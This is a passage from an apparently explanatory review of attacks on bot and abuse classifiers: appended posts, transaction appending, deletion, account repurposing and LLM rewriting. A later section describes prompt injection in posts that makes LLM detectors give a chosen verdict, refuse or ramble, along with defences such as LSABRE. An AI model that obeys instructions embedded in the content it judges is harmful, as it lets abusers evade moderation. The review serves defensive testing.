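| Full PETGEN, against HRNN | 27.0% | 21.2% |
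| Attack task alone, against TIES | 25.0% | 45.3% |
| Full PETGEN, against TIES | 24.0% | 35.8% |

On Wikipedia, attack training made almost no difference. The basic generator, trained only to write like the users in the dataset, had an attack rate half a percentage point below full PETGEN's rate against HRNN. The dataset has 794 accounts, so that gap is four accounts at most. He and colleagues don't state which classifier the basic generator was tested against, but if it was TIES, the basic generator did better than full PETGEN.

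The Wikipedia classifiers were evidently unstable, and almost any plausible new edit could change the verdict on an account near the threshold. This is a problem even without an attacker, because an honest editor's next edit could do the same. Every test of appended posts therefore needs a control that adds each account's real next post and counts the reversals. If real posts reverse 20% of the correct verdicts and generated posts reverse 27%, only seven percentage points are due to the attack. A defence that learns to recognise attack posts would not correct the other 20 points.

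On Yelp, the attack task alone reached 45.3% against TIES, nearly four times the rate of the basic generator and well above full PETGEN. The tasks that keep a post relevant and in the user's style therefore reduce its effect on the classifier. A platform that doesn't check new posts for style or relevance should test with the attack task alone, since an attacker there has no reason to use the weaker full PETGEN.

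### Language models as the writer

PETGEN uses an outdated generator, a recurrent network from the 2018 text generator RelGAN. For the Wikipedia experiments, it had to learn to write from a dataset of 11,547 edits. An attacker today can ask a large language model for a fluent post on any subject and give it a few of the account's earlier posts to imitate.

In the 2025 study that introduced ROBAD, He and colleagues used both PETGEN and LLaMA, a general-purpose language model, to write the added post. LLaMA lowered F1 slightly more than PETGEN did in three of the four tests on HRNN and TIES, apparently without any training against the classifiers. On Yelp, though, neither attack had much effect on TIES. PETGEN lowered its F1 score from 0.683 to 0.661, and LLaMA lowered it to 0.659. PETGEN's effect was about an eighth of what it had been in 2021 on the same dataset and kind of classifier. He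 and colleagues don't explain the difference, but they trained the later models with other settings, including a learning rate 100 times as high, which may have made TIES more stable. The 2021 figures may therefore not apply to a newly trained classifier.

In Orenstein and Birman's tests of language models as classifiers, added text lowered the accuracy of Llama and Gemma more than rewriting the accounts' tweets did.

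Better writing also affects detection. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, describes a tool called StyloCPA that tracks an account's writing style and looks for sudden shifts, which may mean that someone has sold or automated the account. A single appended post gives such a tool very little text to analyze compared with a long run of generated posts. *TRACE-Bot* (2026), a bot detector, estimates the likelihood that a language model wrote an account's tweets, but uses this estimate only as supporting evidence because text from modern models can evade the estimators. Honest people also use these models, so machine-written text alone is a poor reason to flag an account.

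### A few purchases at the end of a bank record

Fursov and colleagues found that appending also works on histories that contain no prose, such as bank clients' transactions. Unlike the PETGEN study, theirs compares adding items at the end with replacing items inside the history. Each transaction has an amount, a time and a type, such as groceries or a cash withdrawal. They trained the target model on 65% of each dataset and the attacker's surrogate on the other 35%, so the attacker had the same kind of data as the bank, but from different clients.

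They chose the purchases in two main ways. The gradient method starts with random purchases, calculates how their vectors should change to increase the surrogate's error, and substitutes the purchase types whose vectors are closest to the result. Sampling Fool draws many candidate sets of purchases from a language model trained on purchase histories and keeps the set that misleads the surrogate most. An attacker can use either method to add purchases to a history or replace existing ones. The table shows the share of predictions that changed in the black-box tests and the number of purchases involved.

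| What the model predicts | Average length of history | Appended by Sampling Fool | Appended by gradient | Replaced by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 86 | 51% with 2 | 53% with 4 | 51% with 1.8 on average |
| Age group, second dataset | 42.5 | 75% with 2 | 81% with 4 | 79% with 3.5 on average |
| Whether the client will leave | 48.4 | 38% with 2 | 54% with 4 | 53% with 8.7 on average |
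| Whether the client will default | 268 | 27% with 6 | 56% with 6 | 33% with 8.4 on average |

Adding entries to the end of a history was about as effective as replacing existing ones, so an attacker who can't change past entries loses little. Adding was more effective against models that predict loan defaults, where six purchases at the end of a long record changed over half the predictions.

Fursov and colleagues conclude that changing no more than two transactions on average fools a model at least 80% of the time. The black-box results in the table, where both the target and the surrogate were recurrent networks, come close to this on only one of the four datasets. On the second age dataset, a version of Sampling Fool that adds two purchases one after the other changed 88% of predictions by one measure, although another measure in the same table implies 78%. In the same tests, two added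 purchases changed between 38% and 55% of predictions on the first age dataset and the data on departing clients. Attackers with full access to the model did better and could change practically every prediction on the first age dataset by replacing about 2.5 purchases.

These percentages count every changed prediction, including any that were wrong before the attack and right after it, so they are not attack rates in the sense used for PETGEN. On the first age dataset, the target model was right only 56% of the time before the attack, so the attack could have accidentally corrected many predictions.

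Appending also worked on a convolutional network, which Fursov and colleagues describe as unaffected by an item's position. On the first age dataset, two appended purchases changed 91% of that network's predictions and four changed 98%, even though the surrogate was a recurrent network. The extra weight that recurrent networks may give to recent items therefore can't fully explain why appending works.

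The choice of surrogate made a large but unpredictable difference. Fursov and colleagues attacked a recurrent target by appending two purchases to each history. On the second age dataset, this changed 75% of predictions with a recurrent surrogate but only 18% with a convolutional one. On the first age dataset, switching to the convolutional surrogate raised the share from 51% to 60%. If an attack fails with one surrogate, a tester should try others before concluding that the classifier is safe.

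The attack is also cheap. In a test on the first age dataset, adding one purchase with a spending limit of 300 changed 91% of predictions, and a limit of 10,000 raised this only to 99%. The model evidently relied mostly on the type of purchase and little on the amount. The black-box attack in the table changed only 53% of predictions with four purchases, so the attacker in this test may have had access to the target model or attacked a different type of network.

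Among clients who might leave the bank, a long history gave some protection. The attacks changed fewer predictions for clients with long records, and successful attacks had to add more purchases. This is consistent with mean pooling, which gives each added purchase less weight when the record is longer.

### Training against the attack and detecting it

Fursov and colleagues tested two defences. The first was adversarial training. On the second age dataset, which has 6,886 clients, about 15,000 attacked histories, or more than two per client, were enough to make the model robust against most of the attacks. The original form of Sampling Fool, which replaces purchases inside the history, still worked afterwards, but less well.

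The other defence was the separate detector described earlier, which was right at least 96.7% of the time when the attacker appended purchases. Since a bank client can usually only append them, Fursov and colleagues consider most realistic attacks detectable.

However, the test data contained equal numbers of attacked and genuine histories, and real attacks are much rarer. Suppose 100 of 10,000 histories are attacked and the detector is right 96.7% of the time on both kinds. It will catch about 97 of the attacked histories and wrongly flag about 327 genuine ones, so more than three-quarters of the clients it flags will be innocent. The bank can use a detector like this to select cases for closer review, but it shouldn't reject clients based on its output alone.

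The appended purchases were easy to detect partly because the gradient method kept choosing the same ones. On the first age dataset, it used only about 15 of the 187 purchase types. PETGEN's posts might also be easy to detect because their vocabulary is narrow, but He and colleagues did not train a detector on them. A tester who has generated a few thousand attack posts can easily train one. If it works, the next step is to test it on posts from a different generator.

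Attacks on recommender systems face the same trade-off between strength and plausibility. In a "profile pollution" attack, someone inserts items into users' histories to change what the system recommends. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that inserting random popular items has a limited effect, while items chosen by gradient methods are more effective but often don't fit the user's behaviour, so modern defences detect them easily. Newer attacks try to achieve both strength and plausibility. *Potent but Stealthy* (2025) allows only a few replaced items per history and rewards the attack for keeping the history close to normal behaviour. Later attacks are therefore likely to be less conspicuous than those Fursov and colleagues tested.

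An added item can also trigger a backdoor, a hidden rule that someone has planted in the model. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) describes models that give the answer the attacker wants when a particular short sequence of transactions appears. In most cases, one to three specific transactions were enough. The altered model behaves much like the original on ordinary data, so normal accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor. The attacker needs access to the training process or the model itself, so this attack mainly concerns platforms that use models or training data from outside.

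### Adding items to protect privacy

People can use the same technique to protect their privacy. For example, a classifier can infer which city someone lives in from their ratings of apps on Google Play. *AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) proposes software, such as a browser extension, that modifies a user's ratings slightly so that the classifier guesses wrong. The user can let it change existing ratings, add ratings for other apps, or do both.

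AttriGuard doesn't know which classifier the snooper will use, so it trains its own as a surrogate. For each possible city i, it looks for the smallest change rᵢ to the user's ratings x that makes the surrogate predict that city:

minimise the number of changed ratings in rᵢ, subject to C(x + rᵢ) = i

At each step, it calculates which single rating change would move the prediction furthest towards city i, makes that change and checks the result.

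The software then picks one of the cities at random and applies the corresponding change. Ideally, it would pick each city as often as that city occurs in the population, so that the classifier's answer would reveal nothing about this particular user. But some cities require many changed ratings, and the user sets a limit, β, on the average number. AttriGuard therefore chooses the probabilities Mᵢ that stay closest to the ideal ones, pᵢ, within that limit. The solution is

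Mᵢ = pᵢ / (μ‖rᵢ‖ + λ), with μ = (1 − λ) / β

where ‖rᵢ‖ is the number of ratings changed and λ is a number that the software solves for. Suppose there are two equally common cities, the classifier already predicts the first, and six changes would make it predict the second. Choosing each half the time would cost three changes on average. If the limit is two, the software chooses the second city only a third of the time. The formula gives the same answer with λ = 0.75 and μ = 0.125.

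Jia and Gong tested this on 16,238 people who had rated 23.2 apps each on average and had lived in one of 25 cities. Without protection, a neural network inferred the right city for 39% of the test users, compared with 10% for always guessing the most common city. Changing an average of three or four ratings per user reduced the accuracy of several classifiers to below that 10% baseline. When AttriGuard's surrogate and the snooper's classifier had no training data in common, four changes still kept the snooper's accuracy below 15%.

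These results come from the setting that allows both new and changed ratings. Adding ratings alone was less effective than doing both, but more effective than only changing existing ones. A typical user had rated only 0.23% of the 10,000 apps in the study, so an attacker could add far more ratings than they could change.

A platform might also consider some of the snooper's countermeasures as defences. Adversarial training made almost no difference. Simplifying the whole table of users and ratings, so that only its broad patterns remained, helped the classifier resist the changes but reduced its accuracy on unprotected users from 39% to 27%.

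AttriGuard is only partly comparable to attacks on account-level classifiers, because it works on an unordered list of ratings and Jia and Gong consider only data that the user publishes once. They note that a snooper who follows a user's ratings over time could learn more. AttriGuard's changes are also larger relative to the record. Four ratings are about a sixth of the average user's 23, while PETGEN adds one post to a history that typically has nine reviews or 15 edits.

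A detector trained to look for out-of-character additions may also flag people who use privacy tools like this one. Their histories would contain the same kind of carefully chosen, slightly odd items as an attacker's, so the platform could tell them apart only by the rest of the account's behaviour.

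## Attacks that rewrite, delete or repurpose the history

An account owner who can change or remove old posts doesn't need to outweigh them with new ones. Twitter users could not edit tweets when He and colleagues wrote *PETGEN* in 2021, but a year later Twitter began testing an edit button for paying subscribers (Fortune, 2022).

### What platforms allow

An attacker on X can't clean up old posts by editing them, because X still limits editing to recent posts. X's *About Edit post*, a help page for users, says that X Premium subscribers can edit a post up to five times within an hour of publishing it. X's *Edit Posts*, a page for developers, puts the limit at 30 minutes. According to both pages, users can't edit polls, advertisements or replies to other people. Readers see a label on an edited post and can open its earlier versions.

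Edits can still hide spam despite the short editing window. X's API returns the newest version of a post by default, and the post keeps the likes it earned before the edit. A spammer could post a link to a scam, leave it up for 20 minutes and then replace it with a comment about the weather. A classifier that ran after the edit and read only the default version would miss the link. It could request the earlier version through the API, unless the owner had deleted the post, since deletion removes every version.

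Deletion is much less restricted. X's *How to delete a Post* tells users they can only delete posts one by one, but X also lets outside applications delete posts for them, so software can clear a long history quickly. The help page also explains how to start over without losing a username. The user opens a second account under a temporary username and then swaps the two, so the original username leads to an account with no history.

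### How much people delete

Researchers usually can't see deleted posts, so they know little about how often attackers use deletion. For *Manipulating Twitter Through Deletions* (2022), Torres-Lugo, Pote and colleagues used a paid service that notifies developers of every deleted tweet so that the developers can delete their own copies. Each notice gives the account, the tweet's ID and the time, but not the text. They collected notices for 30 days in April and May 2021 and kept only accounts that had deleted at least ten tweets in a day, which left almost 1.2 billion deletions by 11.6 million accounts.

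Most of these accounts were probably harmless. About 68% deleted tweets on only one of the 30 days, and on a typical day the median was 16 tweets. But 27,065 accounts deleted tweets every day. These daily deleters tended to remove recent tweets, with a median age of 39 days, whereas half of the one-day deleters removed tweets with a median age of 375 days or more. Someone who clears out old tweets once may want privacy. Accounts that deleted more often also tended to get higher scores from BotometerLite, a bot detector.

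The clearest abuse involved Twitter's limit of 2,400 tweets a day. Some accounts reached the limit, deleted what they had posted and started again. Torres-Lugo and colleagues found them by calculating

tweets posted in a day = change in the account's tweet count + tweets deleted

If an account's tweet count rises by 100 on a day when it deletes 2,900 tweets, it must have posted 3,000. By this measure, 1,715 accounts broke the daily limit at least once and 120 did so repeatedly, some of them posting over 26,000 tweets in a day.

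The figure of 120 is more reliable than 1,715 because Twitter's tweet counts were sometimes out of date, which could make a day's total look far too high, and some accounts, such as Amazon's customer service, may have had permission to exceed the limit. By September 2021, Twitter had suspended only 13 of the 1,715 accounts (0.76%), compared with 7.3% of the one-day deleters. Torres-Lugo and colleagues take this as a sign that Twitter was not acting against the practice, but it could also mean that many of the 1,715 had done nothing wrong.

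Other research gives examples of accounts deleting tweets to hide their activity. Torres-Lugo and colleagues cite a study of coordinated accounts that posted large numbers of tweets to create a trending topic, then deleted them to conceal the trend's origin. *The Manufacture of Partisan Echo Chambers by Follow Train Abuse on Twitter* (2020) examined accounts in schemes where users follow one another to gain followers, and found that some routinely deleted tweets in bulk. Typical users delete between 1 and 1.6 tweets a day, according to the paper.

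An outside tester can estimate the minimum number of deletions from public tweet counts. If a count drops from 500 to 400 overnight, the account has deleted at least 100 tweets, but it may have deleted 150 and posted 50. When Torres-Lugo and colleagues compared such estimates with the platform's deletion notices, the estimates averaged 94 deletions a day and the true figure was 171. X still documents a stream of these notices for developers, so a well-funded tester may be able to count deletions directly.

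### How deletion changes a verdict

Torres-Lugo and colleagues did not test whether deletions changed the verdict of any account-level classifier. The pooling rules described earlier at least show what to expect. Suppose a classifier averages the scores of all posts and flags an account at 0.5 or above. An account has 15 malicious posts that score 0.7 and five harmless ones that score 0.1, so its mean is 0.55. Write n for the number of posts, m for their mean, t for the threshold, a for the score of each deleted post and j for the number of deletions. The account escapes when

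- (nm − ja) / (n − j) < t
- j > n(m − t) / (a − t), as long as a is greater than t

Here j must be greater than 20 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 5, so the owner has to delete six posts. Adding three harmless posts would also work. Deletion takes more posts because each malicious post is only 0.2 above the threshold, while each new harmless post would be 0.4 below it. If all 20 posts scored 0.7, deletion wouldn't help, because the mean would still be 0.7.

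Under maximum pooling, adding posts never helps the owner evade the classifier. Deletion works, but the owner would have to remove all 15 malicious posts, which would leave nothing to flag.

Deletion also helps against a classifier that reads only the latest 20 posts. If an account published 20 harmless posts and then 20 malicious ones, each malicious post the owner deletes brings an older, harmless post back into the window. Under mean pooling, seven deletions are enough to evade the classifier; without deleting anything, the owner would have to write seven new harmless posts. An attacker can prepare for this by letting an account build up ordinary posts before using it for abuse.

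All of this assumes that the classifier recalculates its score from the remaining posts. If the platform stores the scores of deleted posts, deleting them changes nothing, which is one reason for an operator to keep records.

An attacker loses more by deleting a post if the post needs to stay up for a long time. The paid reviewer needs the ten five-star reviews to remain visible, so deleting them would defeat the purpose. A tweet that promotes a scam or pushes a hashtag may have had most of its effect within hours, so the attacker may lose little by deleting it after that.

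### Accounts with a new identity

An owner can also keep an account's followers and replace everything else. *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) describes a Turkish account that posed as an attractive young woman and posted romantic quotes until it had 40,000 followers. Someone then bought it on an underground forum, deleted the old tweets and used it to attack a civic group during the 2015 elections. In September 2022, the account still had 34,000 of its followers.

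Elmas and colleagues define misleading repurposing as giving an account a new identity or purpose in a way that hides what it was before. The term doesn't cover a woman who updates her account after taking her husband's name, or the US president's official account passing to a new president.

To find cases, the researchers used the Internet Archive's 1% sample of tweets from September 2011 to June 2020. Each archived tweet includes a copy of the author's profile at the time. Of the 446 million accounts in the sample, 59 million had changed their handle, the name that appears in the account's web address. The researchers compared the last profile under the old handle with the first under the new one. They labelled examples by hand among accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed influence operations and among popular accounts with at least 5,000 followers.

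Their first classifier used only the account's display name and description. For each, it calculated

distance = number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer text

Changing "John Doe" to "Jane Doe" takes three edits in an eight-character name, so the distance is 3/8, or 0.375. The classifier flagged an account if the distance was above 0.721 for the name and above 0.742 for the description. Later versions added features such as similarity of meaning, follower counts and writing style.

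The method flagged 180,689 changes of identity on 106,548 of the 1.57 million popular accounts it was applied to, all of which were active in early 2020. These counts are very uncertain. When two of the researchers checked 1,000 popular accounts that the first classifier had flagged, they agreed that 562 were repurposed and 127 were not, and they were unsure or disagreed about the other 311. The later versions still wrongly flagged between 36% and 55% of the non-repurposed accounts in the popular test set, though these were difficult cases because all of them had drastically changed their names and descriptions.

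Repurposing often goes together with deletion. The tweet count fell in 519 of 1,595 repurposings (about a third), compared with 75 of 1,385 other handle changes (5%). Many deletions don't show up in tweet counts, so the true share in both groups is probably higher. But some owners leave the old posts in place, including those of a previous owner.

If the cat videos remain on the repurposed account, an account-level classifier receives a long run of harmless posts followed by a few malicious ones, and mean pooling will favour the attacker. If the new owner has deleted them, the classifier receives a short history attached to an old profile with many followers. Elmas and colleagues point out that many platforms treat an account's age and follower count as evidence of credibility, and a buyer gets both with the account. They didn't test a bot detector on repurposed accounts, so the size of the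 effect is unknown.

A change in writing style might reveal that an account has a new owner. On its own, the style classifier found 57% of the repurposed accounts in the state-linked group and 35.5% in the popular group. These figures may underestimate the method, because the researchers had only about 1% of each account's tweets, while a platform has all of them, at least until the owner deletes them.

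When Elmas and colleagues wrote their paper, Facebook kept a log of old names and told followers when a popular page changed its name, and Reddit did not let accounts change names. Twitter and YouTube had no comparable safeguards. By May 2022, Twitter had suspended only 20.7% of the flagged accounts, possibly because its rules did not explicitly prohibit repurposing.

### Rewriting posts with a language model

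A language model can reword a bot's posts so that they sound human but carry the same message. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Bot Say?*, tried four ways of doing this on the bots in TwiBot-20:

- Simple rewriting asks the model to make a post sound like a genuine user's.
- Imitation gives the model similar posts by real people to copy.
- Classifier feedback has the model revise a post several times. After each attempt, a separate text classifier scores how bot-like the post looks, and the model tries to lower the score.
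- Trait adjustment first asks the model to summarise how similar posts by bots and humans differ, then has it rewrite the post accordingly.

The researchers used LLaMA2-70B and ChatGPT as rewriters. They also asked the models to change the bots' connections by choosing one account to follow from five random candidates and one to unfollow from those the bot already followed.

The targets included BotPercent, BotRGCN (a graph neural network) and a group of ChatGPT-based detectors that Feng and colleagues had trained on 1,000 labelled examples. Each detector in the group used a different part of the account, and a majority vote decided the verdict. Each cell in the table gives accuracy after changes by LLaMA2-70B, then after changes by ChatGPT.

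| Change to the bots | BotPercent | BotRGCN | ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5% | 73.7% | 89.9% |
| Simple rewriting | 71.6%, 68.0% | 73.5%, 71.9% | 88.5%, 89.6% |
| Imitation | 68.9%, 67.5% | 73.2%, 70.8% | 88.3%, 89.0% |
| Classifier feedback | 65.0%, 64.9% | 72.2%, 70.2% | 85.0%, 88.6% |
| Trait adjustment | 68.9%, 66.1% | 72.8%, 71.6% | 89.1%, 87.7% |
| Follow an account | not applicable | 73.1%, 71.5% | 86.7%, 87.9% |
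| Unfollow an account | not applicable | 65.3%, 64.2% | 86.3%, 86.4% |
| Follow and unfollow | not applicable | 59.6%, 63.2% | 86.8%, 87.8% |

Classifier feedback was the most effective kind of rewriting on average. It appears to have lowered BotPercent's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, but this result has two problems.

The column may not describe BotPercent. Elsewhere, the paper reports an accuracy of 84.5% for BotPercent on the same dataset, and 75.5% for RoBERTa, an older language model. The paper also lists BotPercent among the detectors that use connections, yet here it treats changes to connections as having no effect on BotPercent.

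The other, more serious problem is that the figures before and after the attack may come from different test set-ups. After LLaMA2-70B applied the classifier-feedback attack, the detector's accuracy fell from 75.5% to 65.0%, but its F1 score fell only from 0.731 to 0.704. If both measures describe the same test accounts, with bots as the positive class, then the detector caught more bots after the attack (about 42% of all accounts, up from 33%) and flagged many more humans. That makes no sense for an attack that changes only bots. The figures are therefore poor evidence that rewriting helps bots escape detection.

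The results for the ChatGPT group are more consistent. After the same attack, accuracy fell from 89.9% to 85.0%, and the two measures imply that the share of bots caught fell from about 98% to 90%. This is a fairly small loss for an attack that rewrote the bots' posts with a classifier's help.

Changing connections hurt the graph network, BotRGCN, more than rewriting did. The paper's headline claim, that manipulation reduced the performance of existing detectors by up to 29.6%, refers to a relative drop in BotRGCN's F1 score. The score fell from 0.766 to 0.539 when LLaMA2-70B chose accounts to follow and unfollow, without any rewriting. The detector caught a little over half as many bots as before. Following and unfollowing take almost no effort on most platforms, so anyone who relies on a graph model should test it against this attack.

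The attacks also made the detectors' confidence less reliable. Calibration error, the gap between how confident a detector is and how often it is right, rose by an average of 28.4% for the ChatGPT-based detectors when the researchers combined classifier feedback with changed connections. A moderator who reviews only the least certain verdicts could therefore miss some bots.

Rewriting a post is useless to an attacker if it removes the message. Feng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate how similar the original and rewritten posts were in content, and concluded that the rewriting models generally preserved the content. They did not ask people to rate the similarity, or test whether rewritten advertisements still led to sales.

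### Rewriting a whole history

Orenstein and Birman extended these attacks to their three language-model detectors, Llama, Gemma and Mistral, which read an account's whole history in one prompt. They used the same three models to rewrite the bots' tweets. They kept the first three methods and replaced trait adjustment with what they call feature-engineered guidance, in which they prompt the rewriting model to pay attention to features such as a tweet's sentiment and topic.

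Accuracy understates the effect of these attacks. Half of the 2,000 accounts were human and weren't attacked, so a detector could miss every bot and still classify nearly half the accounts correctly. The table therefore also gives the share of bots each detector found. The figures for each attack are averages over the three rewriting models.

| Condition | Llama: accuracy | Llama: bots found | Gemma: accuracy | Gemma: bots found |
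|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91% | 99% | 89% | 87% |
| No attack, six months later | 85% | 84% | 79% | 65% |
| Simple rewriting | 81% | 77% | 64% | 34% |
| Imitation | 89% | 91% | 64% | 36% |
| Feature guidance | 82% | 78% | 57% | 22% |
| Classifier feedback | 86% | 88% | 57% | 22% |

Gemma was far more vulnerable than Llama. Both did worst when Mistral rewrote the tweets with feature guidance, with Gemma detecting only 6.5% of the bots and Llama 64.8%.

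The drop for Llama is hard to interpret because its results also changed without an attack. Simple rewriting lowered the share of bots it found by 22 percentage points compared with the original test, but by only seven points compared with the repeat test six months later. Compared with the repeat test, two of the other attacks appear to have made Llama better at finding bots.

The figures for human accounts suggest that the attacked and unattacked results came from different runs. Llama wrongly flagged 17.7% of humans in the original test, and this figure should not have changed because their accounts stayed the same. In the attack tests, it varied between 11.8% and 17.6%. In one of these tests, Llama's accuracy rose above its score without an attack, to 92.5%, even though it missed more bots. Gemma's losses are too large to be explained by differences between runs. Every rewriting attack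 reduced the share of bots Gemma found, even compared with the repeat test.

Mistral's accuracy stayed between 50% and 65% under every rewriting attack, but Orenstein and Birman say it can't count as robust because it classified almost every account as human even without an attack. The attacks therefore had very few detections to reverse.

The paper is less clear about how much of each history the attack changed. It says the researchers rewrote almost 200,000 tweets, which would fit 1,000 bots with up to 200 tweets each, the limit in TwiBot-20. But it also gives a total of more than 3 million tweets for the 2,000 accounts. If that total is right, the attack may have left most of the bots' tweets unchanged.

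These tests also gave the attacker more freedom than X allows. The owner of an existing account can't rewrite 200 old tweets, and deleting and reposting them would change their dates and lose their likes. The results fit a new bot better, since its operator can pass every post through a language model before publishing it. The operator of an established account can do this only for future posts, and the old ones stay in the prompt unless the operator deletes them. A test of this case should start with a small share of rewritten posts and increase it over time.

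Detectors did not reliably resist text rewritten by the model they were built on. Feng and colleagues found that ChatGPT-based detectors coped better with ChatGPT's edits than with those of LLaMA2-70B, and suggested that a model may recognise its own traces. In Orenstein and Birman's tests of simple rewriting, however, Llama did worst against tweets that Llama had rewritten. A platform therefore can't assume it is safe from attackers who use the same model.

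### Instructions inside posts

A language model that reads an account's posts may also follow instructions in them. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places such an instruction in the material the model is supposed to judge. Orenstein and Birman tested three types, designed to make the model classify the account in a particular way, refuse the task on safety grounds, or keep producing text until it can't give a useful answer. The table gives the accuracy, followed by the share of bots found.

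| Type of instruction | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91%, 99% | 89%, 87% | 52%, 4.5% |
| Dictate the verdict | 47%, 12% | 46%, 0.1% | 50%, 1.5% |
| Trigger a refusal | 57%, 31% | 47%, 2% | 62%, 25% |
| Produce endless text | 42%, 2% | 47%, 2% | 53%, 6% |

Gemma's accuracy of 46% is about as low as the attack could push it. Gemma still classified 92% of the humans correctly, and humans made up half of the sample, so it would have scored 46% even if it had missed every bot.

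The instructions worked even though the prompt repeated the detector's task after the account's data, which is a common protection.

Prompt injection is easier than rewriting a history because the attacker only has to add text. In the paper's example, the instruction comes between the tweets and the final question. A real attacker controls the text of their posts but not the layout of the prompt, so the effect may depend on the order in which the detector lists the posts. The post containing the instruction would also be public, and a person reading it would probably recognise it as an attempt to manipulate a machine.

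Refusals and endless output should also be easy to catch. The detector is supposed to output a single word, "human" or "bot", and Orenstein and Birman describe a check that rejects any other answer. An operator could review accounts that get no verdict instead of letting them pass.

### Defences that use more prompts

Orenstein and Birman tested two kinds of defence. The first changes the detector's prompt, for example by adding a warning that someone may have manipulated the account's text. The second uses a model in a separate step to check whether the text has been manipulated.

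Warnings did little against simple rewriting. The best one, which listed typical signs of manipulation, raised Llama's average accuracy from 81% to 85%, but Llama wrongly flagged about 21% of humans, compared with 15% under the same attack without the warning. A warning without examples slightly lowered Llama's accuracy and raised the share of humans wrongly flagged to 36%. Every warning lowered Gemma's average accuracy.

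The warning that listed signs of manipulation raised Llama's average accuracy against injected instructions from 49% to 80%, and a "known answer" defence raised it to 86%. The second defence includes a request with a known correct response, so a missing or wrong response suggests that the model has followed an injected instruction. With this defence, Llama's accuracy was 97% and 98% against two of the three types of instruction, higher than its 91% without an attack.

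That improvement doesn't show that the model had become better at judging the rest of the history. Only the bots carried injected instructions, so a model could identify a bot by detecting the instruction alone. This is still useful on a platform, where such an instruction is a good reason to suspect an account.

Some of the other results look like errors. When the plain warning was used to defend against instructions that trigger a refusal, Llama flagged 99% of the humans and 9% of the bots. It was wrong 95% of the time, which means it separated the two groups almost perfectly but with the labels reversed. The human accounts carried no instructions, so the attack doesn't explain this result. The tests are worth repeating before anyone uses these defences.

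Separate checks for manipulation were no more reliable. When Llama was used to detect whether a language model had rewritten an account's tweets, it caught between 80% and 92% of the rewritten accounts but also wrongly flagged 37% of the unaltered ones. It detected 98% of the instructions to give a particular verdict, 30% of those to produce endless text and almost none of those that triggered a refusal.

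### The LSABRE ensemble

Because no single defence worked against everything, Orenstein and Birman combined several in a system called LSABRE (LLM-based Social Adversarial Bot Recognition Ensemble). It works in three steps:

1. Several models with different prompts check the account's text for manipulation and vote.
2. If the vote finds manipulation, LSABRE adds defensive instructions to the detector's prompt. Otherwise it leaves the prompt alone.
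3. The original detector classifies the account.

LSABRE also gives a score for how confident it is that the text has been manipulated. The operator doesn't need access to the detector's parameters. The reported results are:

| Condition | Accuracy | Bots found | Humans wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.0% | 92.9% | 12.9% |
| Attack without LSABRE | 72.5% | 56.1% | 11.1% |
| Attack with LSABRE | 86.2% | 85.5% | 13.0% |

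The gain of almost 14 percentage points depends on an unusual comparison. The 72.5% is the average for Llama and Gemma over the rewriting attacks alone, without the injected instructions, which did much more damage. The paper does not say which attacks LSABRE's 86.2% covers. If it covers only rewriting, most of the gain comes from avoiding Gemma. Llama with no defence averaged 84.5% over the same attacks, finding 83.6% of the bots and wrongly flagging 14.6% of the humans, so LSABRE would improve on it by less than two percentage points. If the 86.2% includes injected instructions, the improvement is much larger.

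The paper describes the attacks as strong and adaptive, but none of them adapted to LSABRE. The classifier feedback attack adjusts posts to a separate text classifier, and the researchers tested their individual defences against only one rewriting attack, simple rewriting. A real attacker could look for posts that pass LSABRE's first vote, because accounts that pass it get no extra protection. Orenstein and Birman also chose the ensemble's components based on the results of the earlier experiments and do not mention a separate set of accounts for the final test, so the 86.2% may be too optimistic for new accounts.

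LSABRE would also take a lot of computation, since every model in the first step has to process the account's text before the detector does. It still wrongly flags 13% of humans, which is a serious problem on any platform where most accounts are honest.

Orenstein and Birman used only small open-weight models and left larger ones to future work, so an operator can't infer from their results how a frontier model would respond to the same attacks. Training may matter as well as size. In Feng and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT was right on only 56.6% of accounts when it judged tweets with a few examples in the prompt, and on 76.7% after training on 1,000 labelled accounts. A tester should therefore attack the exact model and prompt that the platform uses, as well as a version trained on labelled accounts if one is available.

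## Attacks through conversations, connections and other accounts

If a classifier also uses material that other people control, its verdict on an account can change even when the account's posts stay the same. Suppose a user wrote "Completely agree" under a recipe last year, and the recipe's author later replaces it with a racist joke. To a classifier that processes each post with its thread, the user's comment now looks like agreement with the joke. If the classifier uses a graph of connections between accounts, a few hundred bots could have a similar effect by following the user.

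### Comments written by other people

*MALCOM* (Le, Wang and Lee, 2020) tests such an attack on news articles rather than accounts. Some fake news detectors analyze the comments under an article as well as the article itself. An attacker who can't edit the article can still open an account and post comments under it.

Malcom generates a comment word by word from the article and a random starting value. Like PETGEN, it trains on several tasks: imitating real comments, staying close to the topics of the headlines, and changing the classifier's verdict. The last task uses the same loss as PETGEN's attack task, except that the attacker chooses one target verdict, "real" or "fake", instead of reversing each correct verdict. For each article, Le and colleagues generate several comments and keep the one closest to its topic.

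The experiments used two datasets: GossipCop, with 4,792 articles from a fact-checking site, and PHEME, with 5,476 rumours and other reports about breaking events. A recurrent network served as the white-box target and as the surrogate for black-box attacks on five other detectors. The table gives the success rates when the attacker wanted the verdict "real". The black-box figures are averages over the five detectors.

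| Comment added | GossipCop, white-box | GossipCop, black-box | PHEME, white-box | PHEME, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real comment copied from a similar article | 50% | 72% | 78% | 75% |
| Copied comment with one word replaced | 80% | 82% | 96% | 82% |
| Malcom | 98% | 92% | 97% | 86% |

Much of this success has little to do with the attack training. A version of Malcom without the style and attack tasks still succeeded 39% of the time on GossipCop and 52% on PHEME. The articles in these tests had no comments yet, so the first comment may strongly affect the verdict whatever it contains. The success rate may also include some articles that the detector would have labelled real anyway. The black-box tests also favour the attacker, because the surrogate and the targets were trained on the same articles.

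Existing comments make the attack only slightly harder. In a white-box test on GossipCop articles with up to 20 comments, Malcom still succeeded at least 80% of the time when the attacker added four comments for every ten existing ones.

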